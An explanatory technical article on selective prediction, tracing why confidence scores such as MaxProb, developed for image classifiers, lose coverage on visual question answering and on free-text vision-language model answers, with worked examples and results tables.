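# Why selective prediction methods built for image classification fall short on open-ended visual question answering

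## What is selective prediction, and what does it assume?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and abstains otherwise. A person or a slower system can then handle the inputs the model leaves unanswered. C.-K. Chow described the idea in 1957 in a paper on character recognition, and later researchers have studied it under the names "reject option" and "selective classification". Researchers developed most of the methods for classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed set, and the modern methods mainly for image classifiers.

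Visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question in words about a given image, resembles image classification in that a model takes an image and returns an answer. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied the standard confidence score of image classification to VQA. Even models with more than 70% accuracy could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions when the error rate on answered questions was limited to 1%. Finding out which part of the method is at fault requires examining each part separately.

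### The answering model, the selector and the threshold

The answering model $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns an answer $f(x)$. In image classification $x$ is a picture; in VQA it is a picture together with a question. The selector $g$ gives that answer a confidence score $g(x)$, either by a fixed formula or through a trained network of its own. The operator then picks a threshold $\tau$:

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)\ge\tau,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x)<\tau.\end{cases}$$

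Moving $\tau$ changes how far down the list of answers, sorted by confidence, the system goes before it stops, but it doesn't change the answers themselves.

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the average error on those inputs. For $n$ test inputs with right answers $y_i$ and an error measure $\ell$ (for a classifier, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one),

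$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau],\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}.$$

A classifier labels ten pictures and gets three wrong. Selector A gives the wrong answers confidences of .90, .60 and .40. Selector B gives the ten answers the same scores, except that it swaps the .90 of one wrong answer with the .70 of a right answer. Each row of the table shows the risk if the system gives every answer with at least that row's confidence.

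| Confidence | Coverage | Selector A | Risk with A | Selector B | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | 10% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| .97 | 20% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| .95 | 30% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| .90 | 40% | wrong | 25% | right | 0% |
| .85 | 50% | right | 20% | right | 0% |
| .80 | 60% | right | 17% | right | 0% |
| .70 | 70% | right | 14% | wrong | 14% |
| .60 | 80% | wrong | 25% | wrong | 25% |
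| .55 | 90% | right | 22% | right | 22% |
| .40 | 100% | wrong | 30% | wrong | 30% |

Accuracy is 70% in both cases because the answers are the same. But the system can answer six pictures without a mistake with selector B and only three with selector A, which gives one wrong answer a high confidence score and so halves the usable coverage.

### Measuring a selector

Coverage at risk, written C@r, is the largest coverage at which risk stays at or below r. In the example, C@0% is 30% for selector A and 60% for selector B, but C@15% is 70% for both, with one error in seven. A C@r figure therefore means little without its r. Differences between selectors tend to show when r is low, because a single confident mistake can then greatly reduce coverage.

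To summarise performance across all thresholds, researchers plot risk against coverage and take the area under the curve (AURC; lower is better). For the ten pictures, this is the average of each selector's risk column, which is .153 for selector A and .092 for selector B. No selector can reach zero, because full coverage includes all three errors. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use the corresponding upper bound on accuracy. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, a perfect ordering gives accuracy 1 at every coverage up to $a$, and accuracy $a/c$ at any larger coverage $c$. For the ten pictures, that means 70% coverage at zero risk and an AURC of .065.

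AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 right-wrong pairs. Selector A orders 16 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.76, and selector B orders 19 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90.

AURC and AUROC can disagree. Cattelan and Silva (2023) explain in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that AURC depends on both the answering model's accuracy and the selector's quality, while AUROC does not depend on the model's accuracy. A classifier with 96% accuracy and random confidence scores has an AURC of about .04. This is lower, and therefore better, than the .065 of a perfect selector on the ten pictures, although random scores are useless for deciding when to abstain. Two risk-coverage curves can also cross, so that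 each system is better over a different range of coverage, which the areas do not show.

Whitehead and colleagues add a measure, Effective Reliability, for people who find it easier to set a penalty for a mistake than to name a tolerable error rate. It gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts $c$ points for a wrong one, gives 0 for an abstention, and averages over all inputs. With $c=10$, answering all ten pictures scores $(7-30)/10=-2.3$. At its best threshold, selector A answers three pictures and scores 0.3, while selector B answers six and scores 0.6. The highest possible score is 0.7, the accuracy when every picture is answered, and a system reaches it only by abstaining on exactly the pictures it would get wrong.

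Whitehead and colleagues set the threshold differently for these measures. For Effective Reliability, they choose it on validation data and then apply it to test data, as an operator would have to. For C@r, they report the largest coverage achievable at risk r on the test data. This is a fair way to compare selectors, but it slightly overstates the coverage a deployed system would achieve, because an operator doesn't have the test answers when setting the threshold.

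### Chow's rule

When should a system abstain, if it can have any score it likes? Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention $d$, somewhere in between. Write $P(y\mid x)$ for the true probability that label $y$ is right for input $x$. Answering $y$ then costs $1-P(y\mid x)$ on average. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable label, at an expected cost of $1-\max_y P(y\mid x)$. Abstaining costs $d$ whatever the input. Answering is the better choice, or at least no worse, when $1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\le d$, that is, when

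$$\max_y P(y\mid x)\ \ge\ 1-d.$$

Under Chow's rule, if an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer when its probability of being correct is at least .8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, for two classes, that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so probabilities of .88 and .96 lead to the same decision.

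Effective Reliability follows the same logic. An answer that is right with probability $p$ scores $p-c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p>c/(1+c)$. A penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer is therefore equivalent to an abstention cost of $d=1/(1+c)$. Whitehead and colleagues use penalties of 1, 10 and 100, so a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above .50, .91 and .99, respectively.

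Often nobody can specify $d$, for instance when the harms from errors and abstentions are measured in different units. The operator may instead fix a target risk and maximize coverage, or fix a coverage and minimize risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three problems have solutions of the same form. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected error, accepts it if that error is below a cut-off, and chooses randomly between accepting and abstaining, with a suitable probability, if the error is exactly at the cut-off. They also showed that the selector can use any score that ranks inputs in the same order as the expected error.

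The proof assumes a finite set of labels and a known joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that knowing these probabilities exactly is impossible in practice. Chow's rule therefore specifies what to estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that a given network estimates it well.

### Where the scores come from

A neural classifier outputs one number per label, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. MaxProb, also called softmax response or maximum softmax probability, uses the largest of these as the confidence score and needs no extra training. Cattelan and Silva note that if the softmax output equalled the true probabilities, MaxProb would be exactly the score in Chow's rule. This makes it the natural baseline when the output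 is only an approximation.

MaxProb works surprisingly well on image classification. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took a network with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and let it answer only when its MaxProb passed a threshold. It still answered 78.6% of the test pictures, with an error of 0.9% on those. On ImageNet, they compared MaxProb with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures uncertainty by how much the results vary. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with MaxProb and more than 20% with dropout. Geifman and El-Yaniv said they knew of no rigorous explanation for why MaxProb works.

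An ensemble is several networks trained from different starting points. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes averaging their softmax outputs label by label and taking the largest entry of the average as the confidence score. If one network gives two labels probabilities of .9 and .1, and another gives them .1 and .9, the averages are .5 and .5, so the score of .5 reflects the disagreement. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that averages each network's own maximum instead. This gives the same pair a score of .9, even though the networks disagree.

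Other methods build the reject option into training. *SelectiveNet* (2019) uses one network with three output heads on top of shared layers. The prediction head gives the label, and the selection head gives a score between 0 and 1. The system answers when that score exceeds 0.5. Training minimises the error on the inputs that the selection head accepts, with a penalty whenever coverage falls below a target the designer sets beforehand. The third, auxiliary head has to predict on every input, which keeps the shared layers from fitting only the accepted ones.

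*Deep Gamblers* (2019) adds an extra output to a problem with $m$ labels, representing the money a gambler keeps instead of betting. If $s_y$ is the share bet on the correct label, $s_{m+1}$ the share held back, and $o$ the payoff, training maximizes $\log(s_y+s_{m+1}/o)$. A lower payoff gives the held-back share more weight, so the network learns to abstain more. Inputs with a large held-back share are then rejected.

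*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), which proposes a related method, compares these methods with MaxProb on CIFAR-10. At 90% coverage, the error rate is 2.89% for MaxProb, 2.43% for SelectiveNet, 2.19% for Deep Gamblers and 1.93% for the new method. The new method makes a third fewer errors than MaxProb, but the difference is less than one percentage point. Some of the improvement comes from better classification rather than better selection, since the Deep Gamblers network already made fewer errors at full coverage (6.12% against 6.79%). Pugnana and colleagues later tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables and found no clear winner, with most differences too small to be statistically significant. Cattelan and Silva cite work by Feng and colleagues in which networks trained with some of these methods selected better when the researchers replaced the special confidence output with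 MaxProb.

MaxProb can also fail on image classification. Among the 84 ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva examined, EfficientNet-V2-XL is accurate, but MaxProb ranks its errors so badly that its risk never drops below 5%, however few images it answers. Rescaling the logits by their overall size and retuning the score, without retraining the network, brought the risk down to 2% at 55.3% coverage. Poor selective prediction on VQA therefore doesn't prove that combining images with questions is the cause, since the problem may be specific to one model and may be easy to fix.

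### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence .8 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. Neural networks often do badly on this measure. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used MaxProb to detect errors, but warned that MaxProb is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation.

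According to Geifman and El-Yaniv, selection only needs a score that ranks answers coherently, and the score's absolute value does not matter. The ten pictures show how ranking differs from calibration. A selector that gives every picture a confidence of .70 is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers are right, but its scores give no way to rank them. Selectors A and B have the same mean confidence (.771) and the same accuracy, so both are overconfident by about seven percentage points overall, yet one allows twice the error-free coverage of the other.

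Any recalibration that maps higher scores to higher scores leaves the order alone, and with it the whole risk-coverage curve. The popular method of temperature scaling is a subtler case. It divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)}=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Whitehead and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their experiments because, they argued, it cannot change how examples are ranked by confidence. This is true with two classes, where MaxProb depends only on the gap between the two logits, and when a model scores each answer independently through a sigmoid function. With a softmax over three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the ranking.

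Changing the temperature can reverse how MaxProb ranks two inputs. At $T=1$, an input with logits (2, 0, 0) has a MaxProb of .79 and ranks above an input with logits (3, 2, −10), which has .73. At $T=5$ the values are .43 and .53, so the second input ranks higher. In the first input, both other labels trail the leading one by 2, while in the second, one trails by 1 and the other by 13. A higher temperature shrinks these gaps, and the two labels that trail by 2 then take more probability together than the single close label does in the second input.

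The pair above swaps order near $T=1.4$ and stays swapped at every higher temperature, so a swap does not require a finely tuned $T$. This weakens the argument of Rabanser and Papernot, who give a similar example, that such swaps matter little because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. Their experiment supports their claim better. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but barely changed their distance from the perfect ordering, while ensembles of five networks reduced that distance most. Cattelan and Silva instead choose $T$ to minimise AURC directly, which makes sense only because changing $T$ can change the order.

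### Visual question answering

*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) defines visual question answering as producing a correct natural-language answer to any question about any image. Questions about the same image can require different skills. "How many dogs are there?" requires counting, "Is it raining?" requires judging the whole scene, and "What is behind the chair?" requires finding an object by its position. The first large dataset, VQA-v1, has about 614,000 question-answer pairs on 204,000 images, all written by paid online workers. VQA-v2 has 1.1 million pairs and matches similar images that have different correct answers to the same question.

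For years researchers treated visual question answering as classification. They collected the answers that occur often in the training data, made each one a label, and trained a network to pick from the list. Whitehead and colleagues define the answering model this way, as a map from an image and a question to an answer space that the dataset supplies. MaxProb, ensembles and trained selectors then apply without any change to the mathematics. But the system cannot give a right answer that is missing from the list, so the best it can do in that case is abstain.

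Newer systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write their answers as text, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of answers. BLIP-2, one of the VLMs that Khan and Fu (2024) study in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, uses a language model with 11 billion parameters. Research on abstention has been slower to change. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that it still deals mostly with closed-set tasks, in which they include VQA with predefined options.

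Scoring an answer in words takes more than a comparison with one label, since people answer the same question differently. VQA-v2 has ten human answers to each question. For a set of human answers, the accuracy of a model's answer is

$$\text{Acc}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{number of human answers that match}}{3},\,1\right),$$

and the final figure is the average of this value over the ten ways of leaving one person out. An answer that one of the ten people gave scores .3, because nine of the ten subsets contain that person and yield 1/3 each. Two matches give .6, three give .9, and four or more give full marks.

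Risk in selective VQA is the average of $1-\text{Acc}$ over the questions that the system answers. This makes 1% risk a harder target than it is for a classifier. If one in ten of the system's answers matches those of only three people and the rest are perfect, the risk is already 1%, even though most people would not call any of the answers wrong. Effective Reliability uses the same partial marks and applies the penalty $c$ only to answers that match nobody's.

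### What the classical methods take for granted

Image classification automatically meets most of the conditions below, but all of them are in doubt when a model answers questions about images in free text.

- There is a fixed list of labels that exclude one another. Franc and colleagues and Geifman and El-Yaniv both begin with a finite label set, and the softmax gets its meaning from it, since probability that goes to one label has to come from the others. In free text, "bike" and "bicycle" would split the probability between them although they agree.
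- Exactly one label is right. Chow's costs are 1 for wrong and 0 for right, with no room for an answer that three people out of ten would give.
- The confidence score reflects the input. A classifier of images has nothing but the image to go on. A VQA model also has the wording of the question, and in VQA-v1, as Kabir and colleagues report, 55.86% of the yes/no questions have the answer "yes". A model can be confident, and often right, on the strength of this language prior (what it would answer from the question alone).
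- Test data resemble the training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that all examples come independently from one distribution, and their guarantees on risk depend on it. With two kinds of input the condition gets harder to check, because an image and a question can each be ordinary while the combination is not.
- Every input has an answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejecting an input because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. A question about the brand name on a blurred label fits neither description well: the object may be familiar, and still nobody could answer from that picture.
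- The operator has access to the model. MaxProb needs its probabilities, a trained selector usually needs its internal representations, and SelectiveNet needs a training run. Khan and Fu point out that the makers of the most powerful models often offer them only through an interface that hides the internals, rules out retraining and may cap the number of queries, and that the terms of use often forbid training another model on the outputs.

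## How much is lost when classification scores are used on visual questions?

Whitehead and colleagues were the first to systematically measure selective prediction on VQA. Their four answering models chose from a fixed list of about 3,000 answers, so the coverage they lost can't be due to generating free text. The two remaining differences from image classification are that each image comes with a question and that answers can earn partial marks.

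### Four models and three selectors

Pythia won the 2018 VQA challenge. ViLBERT and VisualBERT are transformers pretrained on images and text, ViLBERT with two processing streams and VisualBERT with one. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four, uses the image encoder from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. Whitehead and colleagues trained Pythia and CLIP-ViL ten times each and averaged the results, but used one existing copy each of ViLBERT and VisualBERT.

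The answering models were trained on the 443,757 training questions of VQA-v2. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so the researchers divided the validation set into three parts that share no images. They used 86,138 questions to tune the answering models and train the selectors, 21,878 to tune the selectors, and 106,338 for the final test.

They compared MaxProb with two selectors that need training. Vector scaling gives each answer $k$ on the list its own weight and offset,

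$$z'_k=w_k z_k+b_k,$$

and then takes MaxProb of the rescaled logits. Unlike temperature scaling, it can lower the confidence of one particular answer that a model gives too readily. It can also change which answer comes out on top, so accuracy shifts slightly. The other method is a separate small network that predicts how good the answer is.

The table shows coverage at 1% risk on the test questions. Perfect abstention means ranking the model's answers in order of accuracy.

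| Model | Accuracy | MaxProb | Vector scaling | Trained selector | Perfect abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 60.3% |
| ViLBERT | 67.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 68.4% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 64.0% |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 15.7% | 65.7% |

CLIP-ViL can answer about 7,300 of the 106,338 questions with MaxProb, but it could answer nearly 70,000 if the same answers were ranked perfectly. The trained selector more than doubles MaxProb's coverage, but still falls 50 percentage points short of what a perfect ranking would allow.

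### Is the marking to blame?

Partial marks account for little of the gap. If every answer were either right or wrong, a model with 70.0% accuracy and perfect abstention would cover 70.7% of the questions at 1% risk (0.700/0.99). The actual maximum coverage for CLIP-ViL is 65.7%, so partial marks lower it by five points.

MaxProb also does badly on Effective Reliability, even though this metric penalizes only responses that match none of the annotators' answers, not partly right ones. With a penalty of 100, CLIP-ViL scores 2.8 points per hundred questions with MaxProb, 5.3 with vector scaling and 8.0 with the trained selector. Perfect abstention would score 70.0.

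The human answers could also be at fault, so Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand the zero-scoring answers that the systems gave at the threshold for a penalty of 100. About 93% deserved their zero. The rest included paraphrases of a human answer and singulars where the annotators had written plurals. For CLIP-ViL, about 5% of the zeros were unfair with MaxProb and 13% with the trained selector, so these errors make the benefit of training look slightly smaller than it is. Counting the unfair cases as abstentions raised the scores in that run from 1.3 to 1.7 for MaxProb and from 8.7 to 9.3 for the trained selector, and the order of the methods stayed the same. The check did not cover answers with partial marks, which also add to risk.

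### A comparison with image classification

No experiment here tested the same model on both image classification and visual question answering, so any comparison between the two is rough. Geifman and El-Yaniv used MaxProb on ImageNet with VGG-16, whose overall accuracy, judging by their figures, is between 69% and 78%.

| Risk | Coverage on ImageNet, VGG-16 | Coverage on VQA-v2, CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|
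| 5% | 43% | 34% |
| 10% | 60% | 54% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% |

At 20% risk, the VQA and ImageNet models have the same coverage, but at 5% the VQA model's coverage is nine points lower. This comparison has two opposing biases. Partial marks count against the VQA model, but Geifman and El-Yaniv set their thresholds cautiously, to guarantee the target risk with 99.9% probability, which lowers the ImageNet model's coverage somewhat.

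Image classifiers differ widely in how many images they can cover at 1% risk. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, examined 523 ImageNet classifiers with MaxProb. One vision transformer covered 47% of the images at 1% error, while EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach that error rate at any coverage. CLIP-ViL's 6.8% coverage falls within this range, so the low figure alone doesn't show that pairing images with questions makes MaxProb fail.

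### Accuracy does not guarantee coverage

A more accurate model may not raise coverage at every risk level. CLIP-ViL is 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, but with MaxProb it covers 0.7 points less at 1% risk. This difference is weak evidence, because the ViLBERT figure comes from a single run and CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk varied by about 0.7 points between runs with the other two selectors. At 5% risk, CLIP-ViL covers more than ViLBERT (34.1% against 28.6%).

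*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) reports larger reversals on the same test questions with OFA, a newer family of models. With MaxProb, OFA-Base had 74.9% accuracy but could answer only 3.5% of questions at 1% risk. More training data raised its accuracy by 0.3 points and its coverage to 14.9%. For OFA-Large, the extra data also raised accuracy by 0.3 points, but coverage fell from 20.6% to 16.3%. A few mistakes among the most confident answers are enough to cause such swings. The same disconnect exists in image classification, where Galil and colleagues found a vision transformer that was less accurate than EfficientNet-V2-XL overall but stayed above 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, which EfficientNet-V2-XL never did.

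Better calibration does not reliably increase coverage. Vector scaling nearly halved Pythia's expected calibration error, from .170 to .094, but its coverage at 1% risk rose by only 0.4 percentage points. CLIP-ViL's calibration error fell by less than a quarter, from .197 to .152, yet its coverage at the same risk nearly doubled.

Whitehead and colleagues also tested whether the 86,138 questions they had used to train the selector would have helped more as training data for CLIP-ViL itself. In a single run, measured on the 21,878 tuning questions, the extra data raised accuracy from 69.7% to 70.5% and MaxProb's coverage at 1% risk from 3.3% to 6.6%. Training a selector on them instead left accuracy unchanged and raised coverage at 1% risk to 12.9%. At 20% risk, coverage was 83.3% for the retrained model and 82.3% for the selector. A better selector therefore helps more than a better answering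 model when an operator needs 1% risk, but slightly less when one error in five is acceptable.

### How the trained selector works

The trained selector takes four inputs from inside the answering model, whose weights stay fixed: representations of the question, the image, and the two combined, and the logits for all the candidate answers. In CLIP-ViL, the image representation has already passed through layers that mix in the question, so it mostly describes the parts of the image that matter for that question.

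Each of the four inputs goes through its own layer of 512 units. The selector joins the results, passes them through two more layers of 1,024 units and outputs a single confidence score. The network is small, and its exact shape matters little. At 1% risk on the tuning questions, a much simpler linear version reached 10.4% coverage, the standard version reached 12.9%, and a four-layer transformer reached 13.3%.

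The training target matters more. Whitehead and colleagues trained the selector to predict each answer's accuracy score, which is regression, instead of classifying the answer as right or wrong, because a partly right answer fits neither class. At 1% risk, the average error allowed is .01 per question, so an answer that scores .3, with an error of .7, uses up the allowance of 70 questions. It should rank far below an answer that scores .9, which should rank below one with full marks. Right-or-wrong labels can't express that order.

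With the same inputs, the regression version answered 12.9% of questions at 1% risk, while the classification version answered 6.5%. At 20% risk the two were almost level, at 82.3% and 81.6%. Predicting partial marks helps mainly with ranking the answers that have the highest confidence scores, which is where an operator who tolerates little risk sets the threshold.

The trained selector may also learn which answers are synonyms, which can split the probability that MaxProb relies on.

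### Why the selector needs both the image and the question

Whitehead and colleagues trained selectors for CLIP-ViL on one input at a time to find out which inputs are informative. Each figure is coverage on the tuning questions from a single run.

| Input to the selector | At 1% risk | At 5% risk | At 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.2% |
| Question only | 0.02% | 10.8% | 76.3% |
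| Answer logits | 5.1% | 34.6% | 82.0% |
| Image representation with question mixed in | 11.4% | 35.3% | 80.6% |
| Joint representation | 13.3% | 32.9% | 80.2% |
| All four inputs | 12.9% | 36.3% | 82.3% |

0.02% of 21,878 questions is about four. A selector that sees only the question or only the image is useless at 1% risk. At 20% risk, however, the question-only selector does surprisingly well, with coverage only six points below the full selector's. The wording is apparently enough to separate broadly easy questions from hard ones, but not to find a group of answers that are almost all correct.

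The pairs of similar pictures in VQA-v2 help to explain this. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) created them in *Making the V in VQA Matter* by showing annotators a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asking them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The annotators found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, sometimes because a different answer required something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow.

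A model might be asked "Is the man standing?" about two photographs of a man beside a bench, one in which he is sitting and one in which he has just got up. The question and both photographs are ordinary. If the model answers "no" both times, it is right about the first photograph and wrong about the second, but a selector that receives only the question must give both answers the same score. It can either reject both and lose a right answer, or accept both and have a 50% error rate on the pair.

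A selector that receives only the image gives the same score to the answers to every question about that image, and VQA-v2 has about five training questions per picture. For a photograph of a tennis match, "What sport is this?" is easy and "How many people are in the stands?" is hard. The difficulty depends on which detail the question is about and whether the picture shows it clearly, so the combination can be hard even when the image and the question are both familiar.

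This can't fully explain MaxProb's failure, because MaxProb comes from a model that has processed the image and question together. In the ablation, a selector trained on the answer logits alone covers 5.1% of questions at 1% risk, but one trained on the joint representation, from which the model computes those logits, covers 13.3%. The gap points to a further loss inside the model, since a selector can't recover information about likely mistakes as well from the logits as from the joint representation.

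The trained selector's advantage over MaxProb was largest on the hardest questions. Whitehead and colleagues sorted the test questions into three levels of difficulty using labels from earlier research, and set the thresholds for a penalty of 100 per wrong answer. The trained selector answered 1.1 times as many questions as MaxProb among those that need no image, 1.4 times as many among those that are easy with the image, and 2.4 times as many among those that are hard even with the image.

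### What the 2022 study leaves open

Its models are small by present standards, and larger ones do better. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, also divided the VQA-v2 validation set and used a fixed list of 3,129 answers. With MaxProb, ViLT (69.3% accuracy) covered 10.6% of questions at 1% risk, more than CLIP-ViL did at about the same accuracy. BEiT-3 base (73.6% accuracy) covered 18.6%, and BEiT-3 large (78.6%) covered 32.2%. At 5% risk, BEiT-3 large covered 63.2%, more than VGG-16 did on ImageNet. MaxProb can therefore reach double-digit coverage at 1% risk even when a model takes two kinds of input. But even BEiT-3 large reached less than half the coverage that perfect abstention would allow at that risk, and vector scaling gave these newer models only small gains.

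The study also tested every model on the kind of data it had learned from, which favours any method that carries a threshold over from one set of questions to another. When Whitehead and colleagues set VisualBERT's threshold on the tuning questions for a risk of 1%, the risk on the test questions was 1.11% with MaxProb and 1.22% with the trained selector. These differences are small in percentage points, but the selector's risk was about a fifth above the target even under these favourable conditions. The experiment did not measure how far the risk would drift with other images or other kinds of question.

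Finally, the study covers only models with a fixed list of answers. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tested Pixel-Reasoner, an open VLM which generates its answers, on unfamiliar benchmarks, using the log-probabilities of those answers as confidence scores. On V\* Bench, which asks about details in high-resolution photographs, the model's accuracy was 79.6%, but its coverage at 5% risk was only 0.2%. On AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to make models fail, coverage was 0.1% even at 10% risk. These losses are larger than any in the 2022 study, but they combine the effects of generated answers and unfamiliar data, both of which Whitehead and colleagues excluded.

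## Why is the probability of a free-text answer a poor confidence score?

A VLM that writes its answers also gives each one a probability, which can be used as MaxProb. However, this is the probability of one particular string of text, rather than of a label as in image classification. The two would be equivalent only if there were exactly one way to write every answer.

### From labels to strings

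A VLM writes an answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step a softmax spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, which can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. For an answer $s$ of $N$ tokens and an input $x$ (the image and the question), the sequence probability is the product over these steps:

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},x).$$

No system can search all possible strings for the most likely one, so in practice the confidence score is the probability of the string the model generated.

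Sarkar and colleagues argue that softmax normalisation is not feasible over an unbounded set of texts, so calibrated probabilities often cannot be obtained. But the model normalises its probabilities at every step, so the probabilities of all complete strings sum to one, provided the model always stops eventually. The more serious problem is that each probability belongs to one wording of an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a sentence, unlike a class label, usually means the same as many others.

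Chow's rule needs the probability that the answer is right. If $c$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as $s$, that probability is a sum over the set:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s'\in c}P(s'\mid x)\ \ge\ P(s\mid x).$$

A classifier has only one way to express each answer, so the probability of its output is the probability of the answer. A VLM can phrase the same answer in several ways, so the probability of the sequence it generates is only a lower bound on the probability of the answer. The size of the gap depends on how many phrasings the answer has. Underestimating every answer by the same factor would not change their ranking by confidence, but the factor varies because some answers have many more phrasings than others.

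### Long answers and decisive tokens

Every token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below one, so long answers score lower than short ones. A model asked what a man is holding might write "a tennis racket" or "The man is holding a red tennis racket". If each word is one token with probability .9, the three-word answer scores .73 and the eight-word answer .43. A system with a threshold of .5 would return the first answer and withhold the second.

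The usual repair is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar P(s\mid x)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},x)\Big)^{1/N}.$$

With this mean, both answers about the racket score .9. Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of the mean and ranks answers identically. Kuhn and colleagues note that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. It means assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, which they doubt for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers, where longer answers are often less certain. Human answers in VQA are typically a word or two, so the same doubt applies there.

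Averaging also hides the token that decides whether the answer is right. Suppose the question is about a racket's colour, and the model answers in eight tokens, giving "red" a probability of .2 and the other seven .99 each. The geometric mean is .81. A second eight-token answer with a probability of .8 for each token has a mean of .80, so it ranks slightly lower. Yet its uncertainty may all be about phrasing, while the first answer has about a one-in-five chance of naming the right colour. The plain product ranks the two in the same order (.19 and .17). The lowest token probability ranks the second answer higher (.8 against .2), but in another answer the lowest probability may reflect a harmless choice between "holding" and "gripping".

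A better score would give more weight to the tokens that convey the answer. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) describes one such method, Token-SAR, which deletes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning changes, and weights the token's log-probability accordingly. In the answer about the racket, "red" gets more weight than "The" because deleting it changes the meaning more. The paper's own method weights tokens by how strongly they depend on the image.

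These problems matter little when answers are short, and plain sequence probability is a reasonable confidence score for brief, direct answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, on OK-VQA, whose questions need knowledge from outside the picture. They measured each score by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is its improvement over random rejection as a share of the improvement from a perfect ranking. When the model answered directly, sequence probability reached .525, and length normalisation lowered this slightly to .498. Agreement among ten sampled answers reached only .436, although it required ten times as many generations. Four worked examples in the prompt probably helped to keep the answers short.

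### Several wordings for one answer

Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability even when each is a single word. Suppose a model has the following probabilities for two questions:

- What is the woman sitting on? "Sofa" .34, "couch" .30, "settee" .06, "bench" .30.
- What colour is the umbrella? "Red" .50, "blue" .50.

MaxProb is .34 for the furniture and .50 for the umbrella. With any threshold between these values, the system gives its answer about the umbrella, which is a coin toss, and withholds its answer about the furniture, even though 70% of the probability for the furniture lies on a single meaning.

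Free text has no fixed list of answers from which a trained selector could learn the synonyms, and a sentence can be worded in many more ways than a single noun.

### Semantic entropy

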